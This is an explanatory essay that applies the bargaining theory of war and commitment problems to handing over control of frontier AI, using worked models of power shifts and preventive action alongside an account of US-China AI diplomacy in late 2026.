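# Commitment problems in handing over control of advanced AI

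## What a handoff is, and why a good deal can fail

A handoff is a transfer of control over frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at the time, from the actor that leads in building them to another body. The actor giving up control, called the leader, may be a laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic, a state such as the United States, or a coalition of states. The laggards are the rival states or developers that are behind the leader and have to live with what it does. The receiving body is the state, coalition or international organisation that would take control. Supporters hope a handoff would end a dangerous race or keep one actor from gathering too much power. A handoff could leave everyone better off and still fail to happen, largely because nobody can guarantee how the receiving body will use its power once it has control. Political scientists know this problem from the study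 of war.

Control over AI has several parts, and a handoff may not transfer all of them. Model weights are the numbers that a training run produces, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Because weights can be copied perfectly, a leader could deliver them to an international body and secretly keep a set. Computing power is harder to duplicate or hide because it sits in large buildings full of specialised chips. Skilled staff can resign or refuse to move. Control also includes deciding which models to train, what to use them for and who gets access. A government can acquire the power to make those decisions by law, without taking possession of the servers.

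Computing power is probably the scarcest of these at present. In the essay *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, argues that China's abundant electricity cannot make up for its shortage of advanced chips and memory. The shortage also makes it harder for Chinese laboratories to hire, since researchers there have less freedom to try out new ideas. Without the chips and the people, a receiving body could make little use of the weights.

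### Laboratory to state, state to coalition, state to global body

An AI company hands control to a state when it gives its own government authority over its models through nationalisation, a contract or an emergency order. The company can sue if the government later breaks its word, though the courts are part of the same state.

When a state hands control to a coalition, the recipient is a group of governments that mostly trust one another. Forethought, a research organisation, examines this case at length in *An international project to develop AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) The paper covers projects that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee, in particular a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. It lists the realistic alternatives as a project run by the US government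 alone, private companies under regulation, and a global project led by the United Nations.

When a state hands control to a global body, the leader's rivals become members of that body. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares a coalition of allies with a UN-led project. It judges the coalition more feasible, with fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and less risk of stalemate in the Security Council. But the coalition is also less legitimate and less likely to include China, whose absence could lead to racing or conflict. The essay tentatively favors the coalition. Membership matters a great deal to whether promises would hold. The leader may find a coalition of allies easier to trust, but the most worried laggard is left outside with no promise.

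An agreement to stop advancing AI differs from a handoff because it can limit every member without any of them giving its models to anyone else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of states in limiting the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research, while keeping today's safe applications available. Such limits also raise problems of trust, but the leader in AI would not have to give anyone else control of its lead.

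### The bargaining range

In the bargaining theory of war, fighting is a puzzle because it destroys lives and property, leaving the two sides with less to divide than they had before. If both can roughly foresee how a war would end, they could agree to something like that outcome at once and avoid the destruction. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) therefore conclude in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature, that an uneven balance of power or a contested territory cannot explain a war unless one also explains why the parties did not settle.

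Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The stronger state has a 70% chance of winning all of it in a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. Both would do better on average with any split that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80 than with war.

- The stronger side can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from war, so it accepts any deal that gives it at least 60.
- The weaker side can expect 30 − 10 = 20, so it accepts any deal that gives the stronger side at most 80.

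Any split that gives the stronger side between 60 and 80 is therefore better for both sides than fighting. Theorists call this interval the bargaining range. If *p* is the stronger side's chance of winning, and *a* and *b* are the stronger and weaker sides' losses from fighting as fractions of the prize, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total loss from fighting. A very unequal balance of power shifts the range but doesn't close it, and a more destructive war widens it.

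A party's no-deal value is what it expects to get without an agreement, which is 60 for one side and 20 for the other in the example. Baliga and Sjöström point out that a peace treaty is unnecessary if both sides know the balance of power and neither gains by striking first. A division in proportion to strength (here 70 to 30) then holds without one, because each side prefers its share to a war.

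In the case of AI, the prize is a say in how the most advanced systems are used and a share of what they produce. The fight may be a war, an all-out race, a campaign of sabotage or an escalating embargo on chips. A leading state might accept 70% of the votes and revenues in a joint project, and a laggard the other 30%, since both would avoid the losses of a fight. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real odds. Researchers also dispute whether the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to keep imposing its preferred outcomes on everyone else. Still, by the basic argument, a deal that both sides prefer to fighting exists as long as the fight would cause losses and the prize can be split.

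### Three reasons why the parties miss it

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard explanation of why good deals fail in a 1995 article, "Rationalist Explanations for War". Sensible parties can fail to reach a deal that suits them both because they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, because they cannot commit to keeping the deal, or because they cannot divide the thing in dispute.

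Private information matters because neither side knows how good the other's weapons are or how much pain it would put up with. Neither can simply announce the truth and be believed, since a weak party gains by posing as a strong one. According to Baliga and Sjöström, the problem is manageable when only the costs of fighting are secret, because a division in proportion to strength is still acceptable to everyone and a mediator can propose it. The problem is worse when strength itself is secret, because a strong party will insist on a larger share, any weak party would then claim to be strong, and only a willingness to run a real risk of war distinguishes them. In that case no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even if a fully binding treaty is available.

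AI development involves many secrets of this sort. The Los Angeles Times quoted Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, on a common suspicion in the American AI world that China's professed focus on practical applications might be a "fake out" for an AGI programme hidden in the mountains. A country can also bluff by exaggerating its weakness. The newspaper described a pattern in past US-China diplomacy in which Beijing wins concessions by pleading that it is behind.

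Indivisible stakes are the least common of the three obstacles. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of disputes over sacred places, where each side insists on complete possession. With AI, votes, revenues, access and computing time can all be divided, and a party that gives way on one thing can be compensated with another. Carthage avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents. Much of the talk in Washington still treats AI as indivisible. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that policymakers see "a winner-takes-all race". Even a prize that can't be split could go to the winner of a coin toss, but the political scientist Robert Powell observed in 2006 that the loser may refuse to respect the result, which turns the obstacle into a commitment problem.

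A commitment problem is a situation in which a mutually beneficial deal fails because a party will later have reason to break its promise and nothing will stop it. For example, an ageing farmer might offer her land to her nephew. He would take over now, while she can still teach him the work, and in return he would house and support her for the rest of her life. Both would gain. But once he owns the land, supporting her costs him money and gains him nothing further, and if no court will enforce the promise, she depends on his goodwill. He may sincerely intend to keep his promise, but neither of them can know how he will feel after ten years and two bad harvests. So she keeps the farm, grows too old to work it, and both are worse off.

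The farmer lacks a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest or because breaking it will be impossible. In practice she would see a lawyer and take a mortgage on the land, so that a court could seize the farm if the promise were broken. The mortgage is a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. Sovereign states have no court above them to enforce such an arrangement.

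A handoff that looks fair on paper can fail for the same reason. Suppose the receiving body promises the leader 70 out of 100, which is within the range from 60 to 80. The leader considers the body's future members, their interests and its own reduced ability to resist them, and concludes that it could secure only 50 after the transfer. That 50 is the enforceable share of the promise. It is less than the 60 the leader expects without a deal, so the leader refuses. Raising the promise to 80 would not help if the leader could still secure only 50.

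Most commitment problems arise from a power shift, a change over time in what each party could obtain by force or by refusing a deal. Baliga and Sjöström describe a weak government that wants to buy off a rebel group with a permanent share of the country's resources. Everyone expects the government to be stronger in a few years. The rebels can see that it will then have little reason to keep sharing the resources, so they may fight now even though both sides know everything about each other. A laggard is in much the same position when the leader's advantage is growing. In other cases the deal itself causes the shift, as when a payment makes the recipient more dangerous, and a handoff is almost by definition a deal of this kind.

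The model is simple, and AI fits it imperfectly. In its basic form, it has two players, each with a single will, who see the situation accurately and fight at most one war that settles everything. The contest over AI involves several states and companies, and the people inside them do not all want the same thing. Erik Gartzke, another political scientist, has argued that the theory identifies necessary conditions for war but cannot be used to predict when a given war will start. It is better suited to identifying obstacles to a handoff than to predicting whether one will happen.

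### Where things stood in late 2026

The United States and China had by then engaged with each other on AI, but only to a limited extent. The two governments held formal talks in Switzerland in 2024. Attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and steered the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser at the time, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. That November, in Peru, the two sides did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in Washington then faded until spring 2026, when Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities, alarmed officials in both capitals.

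During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House uses Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

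Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included this. After returning to Washington, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

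These statements concern how each country should use its own systems and when it should warn the other. None of them proposes a handoff. OpenAI had gone further in May, when it supported a global governance body under American leadership with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). But the body's stated purposes were safety, standards and oversight, which fall well short of custody over weights and chips.

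American officials meanwhile said openly that they meant to keep the lead. On the day he met Xi, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (News, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on remote access to advanced chips. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, took a milder tone, saying that the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China and was not trying to strangle it, though it would still insist on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*,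 2026). He was speaking about the region as a whole, not AI in particular. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, had put the objection most bluntly in September. Comparing AI with nuclear arms control, he said, "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, 2026, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*). These are two separate obstacles. Better inspection would show whether China was keeping its word, but it would not give China a reason to keep it. Each side also wanted the other to go first. On the Chinese side, an account linked to state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own companies.

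It is also unclear what would make the leader feel safe enough to go first. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, but they seemed to assume that a larger lead is always better.

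## How a growing lead gives rivals a reason to act early

China has reason to fear a larger American lead. If the lead keeps growing, China could get a better deal this year than in three years, and at some point it may prefer preventive action to waiting. Preventive action means using attack, sabotage or coercion now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

A growing lead can give a rival reason to act early even when neither state hates or misreads the other. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon assumes that each side knows the other's motives perfectly and that those motives never change. He compares the two states to gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would like best of all to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to stop them, neither can credibly promise not to. People often keep bargains because they will meet again and could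 retaliate, but Fearon points out that this doesn't help here because the one who is betrayed may not survive to retaliate. A laggard faces a similar problem with a leader that cannot safely attack it today but will be able to next year.

### What the laggard can expect from waiting

Fearon modelled this, and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) restated and generalised the model. Suppose a leading state and a laggard divide a benefit worth 1 every year. Both care less about the future than the present, so next year's benefit is worth *d* today, where *d* is below 1, and the whole stream of benefits is worth *V* = 1/(1 − *d*). Either state can start a war, and the winner takes the entire stream from then on. War costs the laggard *c*. The leader's chance of winning is *p*₁ this year and rises to *p*₂ next year, where it stays.

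The laggard compares two courses:

- If it fights now, it can expect (1 − *p*₁)*V* − *c*.
- If it waits, it can receive at most the whole of this year's benefit, which is 1. Next year it could expect only (1 − *p*₂)*V* − *c* from a war, so the leader needs to concede that much and no more. Seen from today, waiting is worth at most 1 + *d*[(1 − *p*₂)*V* − *c*].

The laggard therefore fights if

(1 − *p*₁)*V* − *c* > 1 + *d*[(1 − *p*₂)*V* − *c*].

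The leader would gladly promise its rivals larger concessions next year to avoid the war. But next year it will be stronger and will have no reason to concede more than the new balance of power requires. When a leading state offers to hand control to a wider body once it has finished its most powerful system, it is asking its rivals to rely on the same kind of promise.

With *d* = 0.9, the stream is worth 10. If the two sides are evenly matched today (*p*₁ = 0.5) and war reduces the laggard's total by 1, fighting now is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to the laggard. Waiting is worth at most 9.1 − 9*p*₂, which falls below 4 once *p*₂ passes about 0.57. So a rise of seven percentage points in the leader's chance of winning is enough to make the laggard fight. If the laggard expects a rise to 0.8, waiting is worth at most 1.9, so it fights. Assuming war also reduces the leader's total by 1, the two sides together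 end up with 8 out of 10, a loss both could foresee.

The figure of 0.57 depends on the leader making a take-it-or-leave-it offer each year and so keeping everything the two sides save by not fighting. Liu and Wen (2021) make the same assumption in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*. Powell's more general result is that bargaining must break down when the power shift in one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side gets what it could have won by fighting. In the example the surplus is 10 − 4 − 4 = 2, and the shift exceeds it once *p*₂ passes about 0.77. Between 0.57 and 0.77, peace could survive if the laggard were sure of a good share of the savings in later years. Rules that gave it a lasting say over the terms could therefore help keep the peace in that range even if they did nothing to slow the leader down, but they wouldn't be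 enough above 0.77.

### Why speed matters

The same rise can be harmless if it takes longer. In this example, the leader's chance of winning again goes from 0.5 to 0.8, but over six years, by five percentage points a year. The table shows what the laggard could expect from a war in each year and the share of that year's benefit it must receive to stay at peace.

| Year | Leader's chance of winning | Laggard's value of fighting | Share the laggard must receive |
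|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 3.5 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 2.5 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 7 onwards | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Every share is below 1, so the leader can concede it. If the whole rise came in a single year, the leader would have to concede 3.1 in the first year to keep the peace, but only 1 is available. Even when the rise is slow, the leader has to give up most of the benefit for six years before it can enjoy its advantage, and nothing American officials said in late 2026 suggested that they were considering such large concessions.

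Part of the difficulty is that the leader has to pay now but will only be rich later. If it could borrow against its future gains, it could pay the laggard more than one year's benefit at once. Liu and Wen cite Krainin and colleagues (2022), who show that access to capital markets can solve the problem in this way. Liu and Wen also cite a model by Schram (2021), in which the declining state avoids a full war by using low-level conflict to slow its rival's rise. Peace in Schram's sense could therefore include a campaign of minor sabotage against AI laboratories, which should worry anyone who hopes for calm.

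The rising state could also slow itself down. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states don't routinely limit their own future power to reassure declining ones, given that states do sometimes create demilitarised zones or abandon arms programmes. A state leading in AI could do the equivalent by spreading its next large gains in capability over several years. It would have to show that it was doing so, which is harder than showing that a strip of land is demilitarised.

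Preventive action can also be economic. Liu and Wen describe the trade war that the United States began with China in 2018 as a declining power's attempt to hold back a rising one. In their account, China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 removed barriers that had kept the Chinese market too small to be worth a fight. They treat the United States as the declining power, but it leads in AI, so each country may think that waiting would weaken its position.

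Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call power shifts this large and fast "exceedingly rare" when they come from economic growth. But ordinary growth rates may be a poor guide to AI, because a small lead could compound if AI systems take over much of the work of building their successors. The laggard can also find fighting worthwhile when it is already the weaker side. In the example, if the leader has a 70% chance of winning now, the laggard fights once it expects that chance to pass about 79%.

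### Promising restraint

So far the leader has been unable to promise a generous share. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a more modest promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to destroy another country's independence, or "trample" it, even if it could. They treat the American government as the leader although companies build the systems, partly because the government can buy what the companies make and rivals may not see much difference between the two. They note that Chinese military researchers saw the success of Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power.

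A promise of restraint faces what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A penalty that deters the United States today may no longer deter it once it has a decisive strategic advantage. For example, forfeiting many billions of dollars might be trivial after AI had multiplied the size of the economy. Other governments usually punish a broken promise by withdrawing cooperation, but a state that dominates everyone else may not need their cooperation.

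They also describe a type-shift problem. A state's "type" is how much it would want to dominate others if it could. This may change when a new president takes office, or when the same officials start to want more power as it comes within reach. Fearon's gunslingers can't trust each other even though their motives are fixed. When motives can change, a rival could be right to trust the present American government and still have to fear the next one.

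Patell and Guest model this as a signalling game, in which one side knows something about itself and tries to convey it through an act that leaves it worse off. Only the leading state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. It chooses an act that reduces its own payoff by *m*. The rival observes the act and decides whether to attack. If the rival attacks, each side loses *c*. If it doesn't, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it. An aggressive leader values domination at *V*_D. The rival loses *V*_B if it is dominated, which is more than *c*, so it would rather fight than be dominated.

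The effect of *m* depends heavily on when and why the leader incurs it. Suppose *m* is a penalty the leader incurs only if it breaks its promise. An aggressive leader then gains *V*_D − *m* from domination and nothing from restraint, so it keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*_D. If domination is worth 100 to it, a penalty of 30 still leaves it 70 ahead. If the penalty is 100 or more, both types of leader make and keep the promise, so the rival doesn't find out which type it is facing but doesn't need to know.

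A cost that the leader bears whatever it does later is useless by comparison. The leader might make a large payment to its rivals now, or commit to a stream of payments over the coming years. Once it has the advantage, those costs are the same whether it dominates the others or leaves them alone, so they can't affect its choice. They don't reveal its intentions either, because any payment large enough to deter an aggressive leader would also deter a restrained one. If *c* = 10 and *V*_D = 100, a restrained leader would pay up to 10 to avoid being attacked, because it would lose 10 in an attack. An aggressive leader would pay up to 110, because avoiding the attack also gives it the chance to dominate.

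This result counts against much of what governments do to reassure each other. Summits, joint research funds and gifts of technology all take money or attention, but an aggressive leader would provide them too. Patell and Guest still find some use for diplomacy, because it keeps lines of communication open and regular contact gives a rival some warning if intentions are changing.

Patell and Guest doubt that voters or foreign governments would impose a large enough penalty for breaking a promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking one to China, especially if the United States gained by it. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about deposits that the leader makes in advance and recovers if it keeps its promise, such as assets in escrow. But the deposit must also be worth at least *V*_D, which is a very large sum if the prize is control over the world.

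The possibility that the leader's intentions will change adds a second condition. Suppose a leader that is restrained now has a probability *q* of becoming aggressive before it gains its advantage. The rival can expect to lose *q* × *V*_B if it waits, and it loses *c* if it attacks, so it waits only if *q* is no larger than *c*/*V*_B. If it would lose 10 by attacking and 100 by being dominated, it can tolerate at most a 10% chance of such a change. Patell and Guest present this as a general weakness of signals, but a penalty that would deter a leader who was aggressive from the start would equally deter one who became aggressive later. The change is dangerous only if the new leadership values domination at more than *m*, so the penalty has to be high enough to deter the most ambitious successor the rival can imagine.

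The model is bleak partly because it assumes the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage unless the rival attacks. Many people who study the subject doubt this, and their doubt affects both whether rivals would attack and how much reassurance they need.

### Would a state attack over AI?

Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive war is. They place Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), at the high end. Hendrycks has also argued, with Adam Khoja, that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people). On this view, a state that lets a rival build ASI first depends on the rival's goodwill for its survival, so attacking early is a rational response. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage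 as a standing deterrent. Patell and Guest place Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the research organisation RAND at the low end, citing their 2025 article "Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't".

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October, come down between the two. They give several reasons for doubting that a state would attack:

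- Nobody has seen a superintelligent system, and policymakers are likely to dismiss the idea as science fiction.
- An attack might not work. Experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme.
- Bombing data centres would be more certain, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to picture either going to war over an activity that looks harmless.

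The first of these was already weaker when the paper appeared, because the American and Chinese governments had set up their dialogue on AI. Officials in both capitals were no longer treating powerful AI as fiction, though the dialogue doesn't show that either group expects a decisive strategic advantage.

Doubt about whether an attack would work exposes a weakness in applying Fearon and Powell's model to AI. In the model, a war permanently settles the laggard's share. An attack on data centres might only delay the leader by a year or two, after which the laggard would face the same problem and an angrier opponent. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work. If they are right, the laggard has less to gain by acting early than the formula implies. But sabotage takes far fewer resources than war, so a state may try it without expecting much.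 Karl Mueller, another researcher at RAND, points out that a cyberattack or an assassination might never be traced to its source, which makes it hard to deter by threatening retaliation.

Nuclear weapons do the most to deter an attack. In the worked example, raising the laggard's cost of war from 1 to 3 moves the smallest power shift that would start a war only from 0.57 to 0.59, because a higher cost also weakens the laggard in every later negotiation. But at a cost of 4, fighting is worth only 1 to the laggard. The leader can match that out of a single year's benefit, so at that cost or higher, no power shift is large enough to start a war. A nuclear exchange would cost the laggard far more than 4.

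The example assumes, though, that the laggard's worst outcome in peace is to receive nothing. A government that feared for its survival would consider the loss much greater and might even risk nuclear war to avoid it. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent, since the United States ran such a risk in 1962 over a shift in the balance of power. They think preventive war would be especially likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and where the United States and China could go to war for other reasons.

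Much therefore depends on whether AI could make a nuclear arsenal useless. Fearon thinks this very unlikely, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy nearly all of an enemy's weapons at once, and no one could test the plan beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its missiles at random and keep its command systems off any network. If Fearon is right, a laggard with a well-protected arsenal has no reason to fear invasion, however far ahead the leader gets in AI. The power shift would then be much smaller than the one Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have in mind.

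Mueller replies that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its arsenal has the same motive to attack as one that is correct. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, warns in the same collection that such a government might feel an "imperative to strike first". So Fearon's argument would prevent a war only if the lagging country's generals accept it too, and they may be reluctant to rely on an American academic's forecast for their country's security.

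### How doubt lowers the price of reassurance

A rival's uncertainty can also make peace more likely. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to trample others. Since all three would have to be true for the worst to happen, the leader can keep the rival's overall fear below the level at which attack looks worthwhile without offering complete assurance.

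Some invented figures illustrate how much difference this can make. Suppose again that the rival would lose 10 by attacking and 100 by being dominated, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 10%. A rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage will hold off only if it thinks the chance of misuse is at most 10%. Now suppose a second rival thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60% chance that the United States would get it if so. This rival can tolerate a 33% chance of misuse, because 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.33 is about 0.1. Measures too weak to reassure the first rival might therefore be enough for the second. If the second rival also expects to catch up in a few years, the assurance only has to last until then.

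In the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk lies in a long period before AGI in which states can't tell how capable their rivals are and may miscalculate. She prefers fast, open progress to slow, opaque progress. Her view is hard to reconcile with the Fearon–Powell model, in which a rapid shift is dangerous even when everyone can see exactly what is happening.

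Rivals are easier to reassure while they doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or near, but those doubts may not last either. If they learn that a leading state's systems have begun to improve very quickly, they will have less reason for doubt. Promises that were enough a year earlier may then no longer reassure them, just when the leader has become harder to punish for breaking them.

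## How giving up control weakens the actor that gives it up

A deal to hand over control itself shifts power away from the leader, whereas the shift a laggard fears from a growing lead will happen with or without a deal. Once the leader has transferred its chips, model weights or legal authority, it has less to bargain with, and the receiving body can offer it worse terms than it promised. Powell traces this problem and preventive war to the same mechanism. One of his examples is Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. The land that Germany demanded contained the country's border fortifications, and within six months of getting it Germany had occupied the rest of the Czech lands.

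### Bargaining over a source of power

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) analyzes how two states divide something that also makes its holder stronger. The main example is territory. Each year one state proposes a new division, and the other either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything for good. The second state's odds of winning depend on how much land each side held the year before, so if it accepts a new division, that division sets its odds for the next year.

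Call the proposer's share of the land *x* and its chance of winning a war *p*(*x*). As before, *d* is what next year's benefit is worth today, *V* = 1/(1 − *d*) is the value of holding everything forever, and *c* is the second state's loss from war. The second state accepts a new division if

(1 − *x*_new) + *d*[(1 − *p*(*x*_new))*V* − *c*] ≥ (1 − *p*(*x*_old))*V* − *c*.

The left side is what the actor gets from using its remaining land peacefully for a year, plus what it could get by fighting next year from a weaker position. The right side is what it gets by fighting now.

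Suppose each state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, and they start with half each. With *d* = 0.9 and *c* = 1, fighting now is worth 4 to the second state. Giving up one percentage point of land is worth 0.49 + 0.9 × 3.9, which is also 4, so it gives way. Next year it faces the same choice from a slightly weaker position and gives way again. After about fifty years it has no land left, although no single concession was a mistake. Fearon borrows the term "salami tactics" for this. If land had no effect on power, the proposer could take ten points at once, but its demands would stop there. A state that knows its concessions will weaken it therefore resists large demands, but it can still lose everything through a series of small concessions.

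The outcome depends on how strongly land affects the odds of winning a war. If small gains in land bring large gains in strength, each concession makes it easier to demand more from the weaker state, and the state that starts ahead ends up with all or nearly all of the land. If the effect is weak, a state loses strength more slowly than it loses land, so at some point it would rather fight for what remains, and the demands stop. In the example, halving the effect of land on the odds stops the demands when the land is split 70 to 30.

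Nobody knows how much giving up control of advanced AI would weaken an actor. If small leads in AI compound, a leader that gave up a modest advantage in computing power could quickly fall far behind. But a leading state with a secure nuclear arsenal could use it to protect some of its interests even after giving up its best AI.

In Fearon's model, bargaining stays peaceful only if power changes smoothly with land. He imagines a river between two states. While each holds its own bank, the second state is hard to conquer, but if it gives up even a strip of its bank, the proposer's army can cross. Suppose this raises the proposer's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Conceding the strip is then worth only about 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 to the second state, against 4 from fighting, so it refuses. The proposer would gladly promise not to exploit the crossing, but it would have every reason to break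 that promise once its troops were across. War follows if the proposer prefers fighting to keeping the existing border; otherwise the border stays where it is. Fearon suggests the Golan Heights as a real example.

Handing over most of a country's advanced data centres could change its bargaining position just as abruptly. But a leading state, unlike the state under pressure in Fearon's model, may face no immediate threat of attack. It would need some other reason to give anything up, such as believing that a shared project is less likely to end in catastrophe. If it doubts the promises made in return, it can refuse and carry on as before.

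### Why the winners cannot compensate the loser

The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient arrangement, whoever holds the rights at the start. Acemoglu (2003), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, asked why politics doesn't work this way. If a dictator's policies keep his country poor, the citizens could in principle pay him to leave with part of the growth that would follow.

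Acemoglu argues that no outside party can enforce a deal in which citizens pay a dictator to step down or change his policies. If the dictator steps down first, the citizens have no reason to go on paying him. If they pay him first and he stays in power, he has no reason to change his policies. So he may block reforms that would produce enough wealth to make everyone better off, himself included, even if he understands how much the country would gain.

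The economists Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested the idea in a laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem*. Players reached better outcomes for the group when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if using them meant shifting political power from one player to another. This suggests that people will give up power when they can make binding promises about it. But losing power in a laboratory game matters far less than losing control of a state's most valuable technology, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of Acemoglu's argument than for the size of the effect.

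### How much the leader must be able to enforce

Suppose a leading state would get 60 out of 100 by keeping control of its AI, but would run a 20% risk of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. Keeping control is then worth 0.8 × 60 = 48 to it. An international body with better safeguards would cut the risk to 5%, and it promises the state the same 60. If the state could rely on that promise, handing over control would be worth 0.95 × 60 = 57, and the state should accept.

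Now suppose that after the transfer the leader could enforce only 30 of the promised 60. If it expects to get no more than that, the handoff is worth 0.95 × 30 = 28.5 to it, and it refuses. To accept, it needs an enforceable share *s* such that 0.95 × *s* is at least 48, which means an *s* of about 50.5. More generally, if keeping control is worth *v* when nothing goes wrong, with a risk *r* of catastrophe, and the handoff reduces the risk to *r*′, the leader needs

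*s* ≥ *v*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *r*′).

A larger promise would not help, because this formula does not include the promise's size. Better safeguards alone would not be enough either, because even a handoff that removed all risk of catastrophe would be worth only 30 to the leader.

The rest of the world would gain enough from the handoff to compensate the leader. Suppose it gets the other 40 while the leader keeps control, which the 20% risk reduces to 32. If the handoff goes ahead and the leader ends up with 30, the others get 70, worth 66.5 to them. They gain 34.5 and the leader loses 19.5. Even if they gave the leader the full 60, their remaining 40 would be worth 38, so they would still be better off than before. The handoff therefore fails for Acemoglu's reason, which is that the others can't bind themselves to compensate the leader.

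A leader that partly trusts the receiving body can accept a lower enforceable share. If it thinks the body will either give it the full 60 or leave it with the 30 it can enforce, it should accept once it puts the chance of getting the full 60 above about 68%. That is a lot of confidence in a body whose membership and interests may change, and the leader would need it before seeing how the body uses its power.

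### Bargaining over power itself

One reply to this argument is that a rising state could limit its own future power. Chadefaux extends the usual model so that each offer also divides military resources, and proves that war then never occurs, however large or fast the power shift would otherwise have been.

The receiving body gains power in a handoff, so Chadefaux's remedy is for it to take less control, until the leader can enforce enough of the bargain to accept it. In the example, the leader must be able to enforce 50.5. The others need 32/0.95, or about 33.7, to be as well off as without a deal. Any distribution of power that lets the leader enforce between 50.5 and 66.3, and the others the remainder, is therefore better for both than no handoff.

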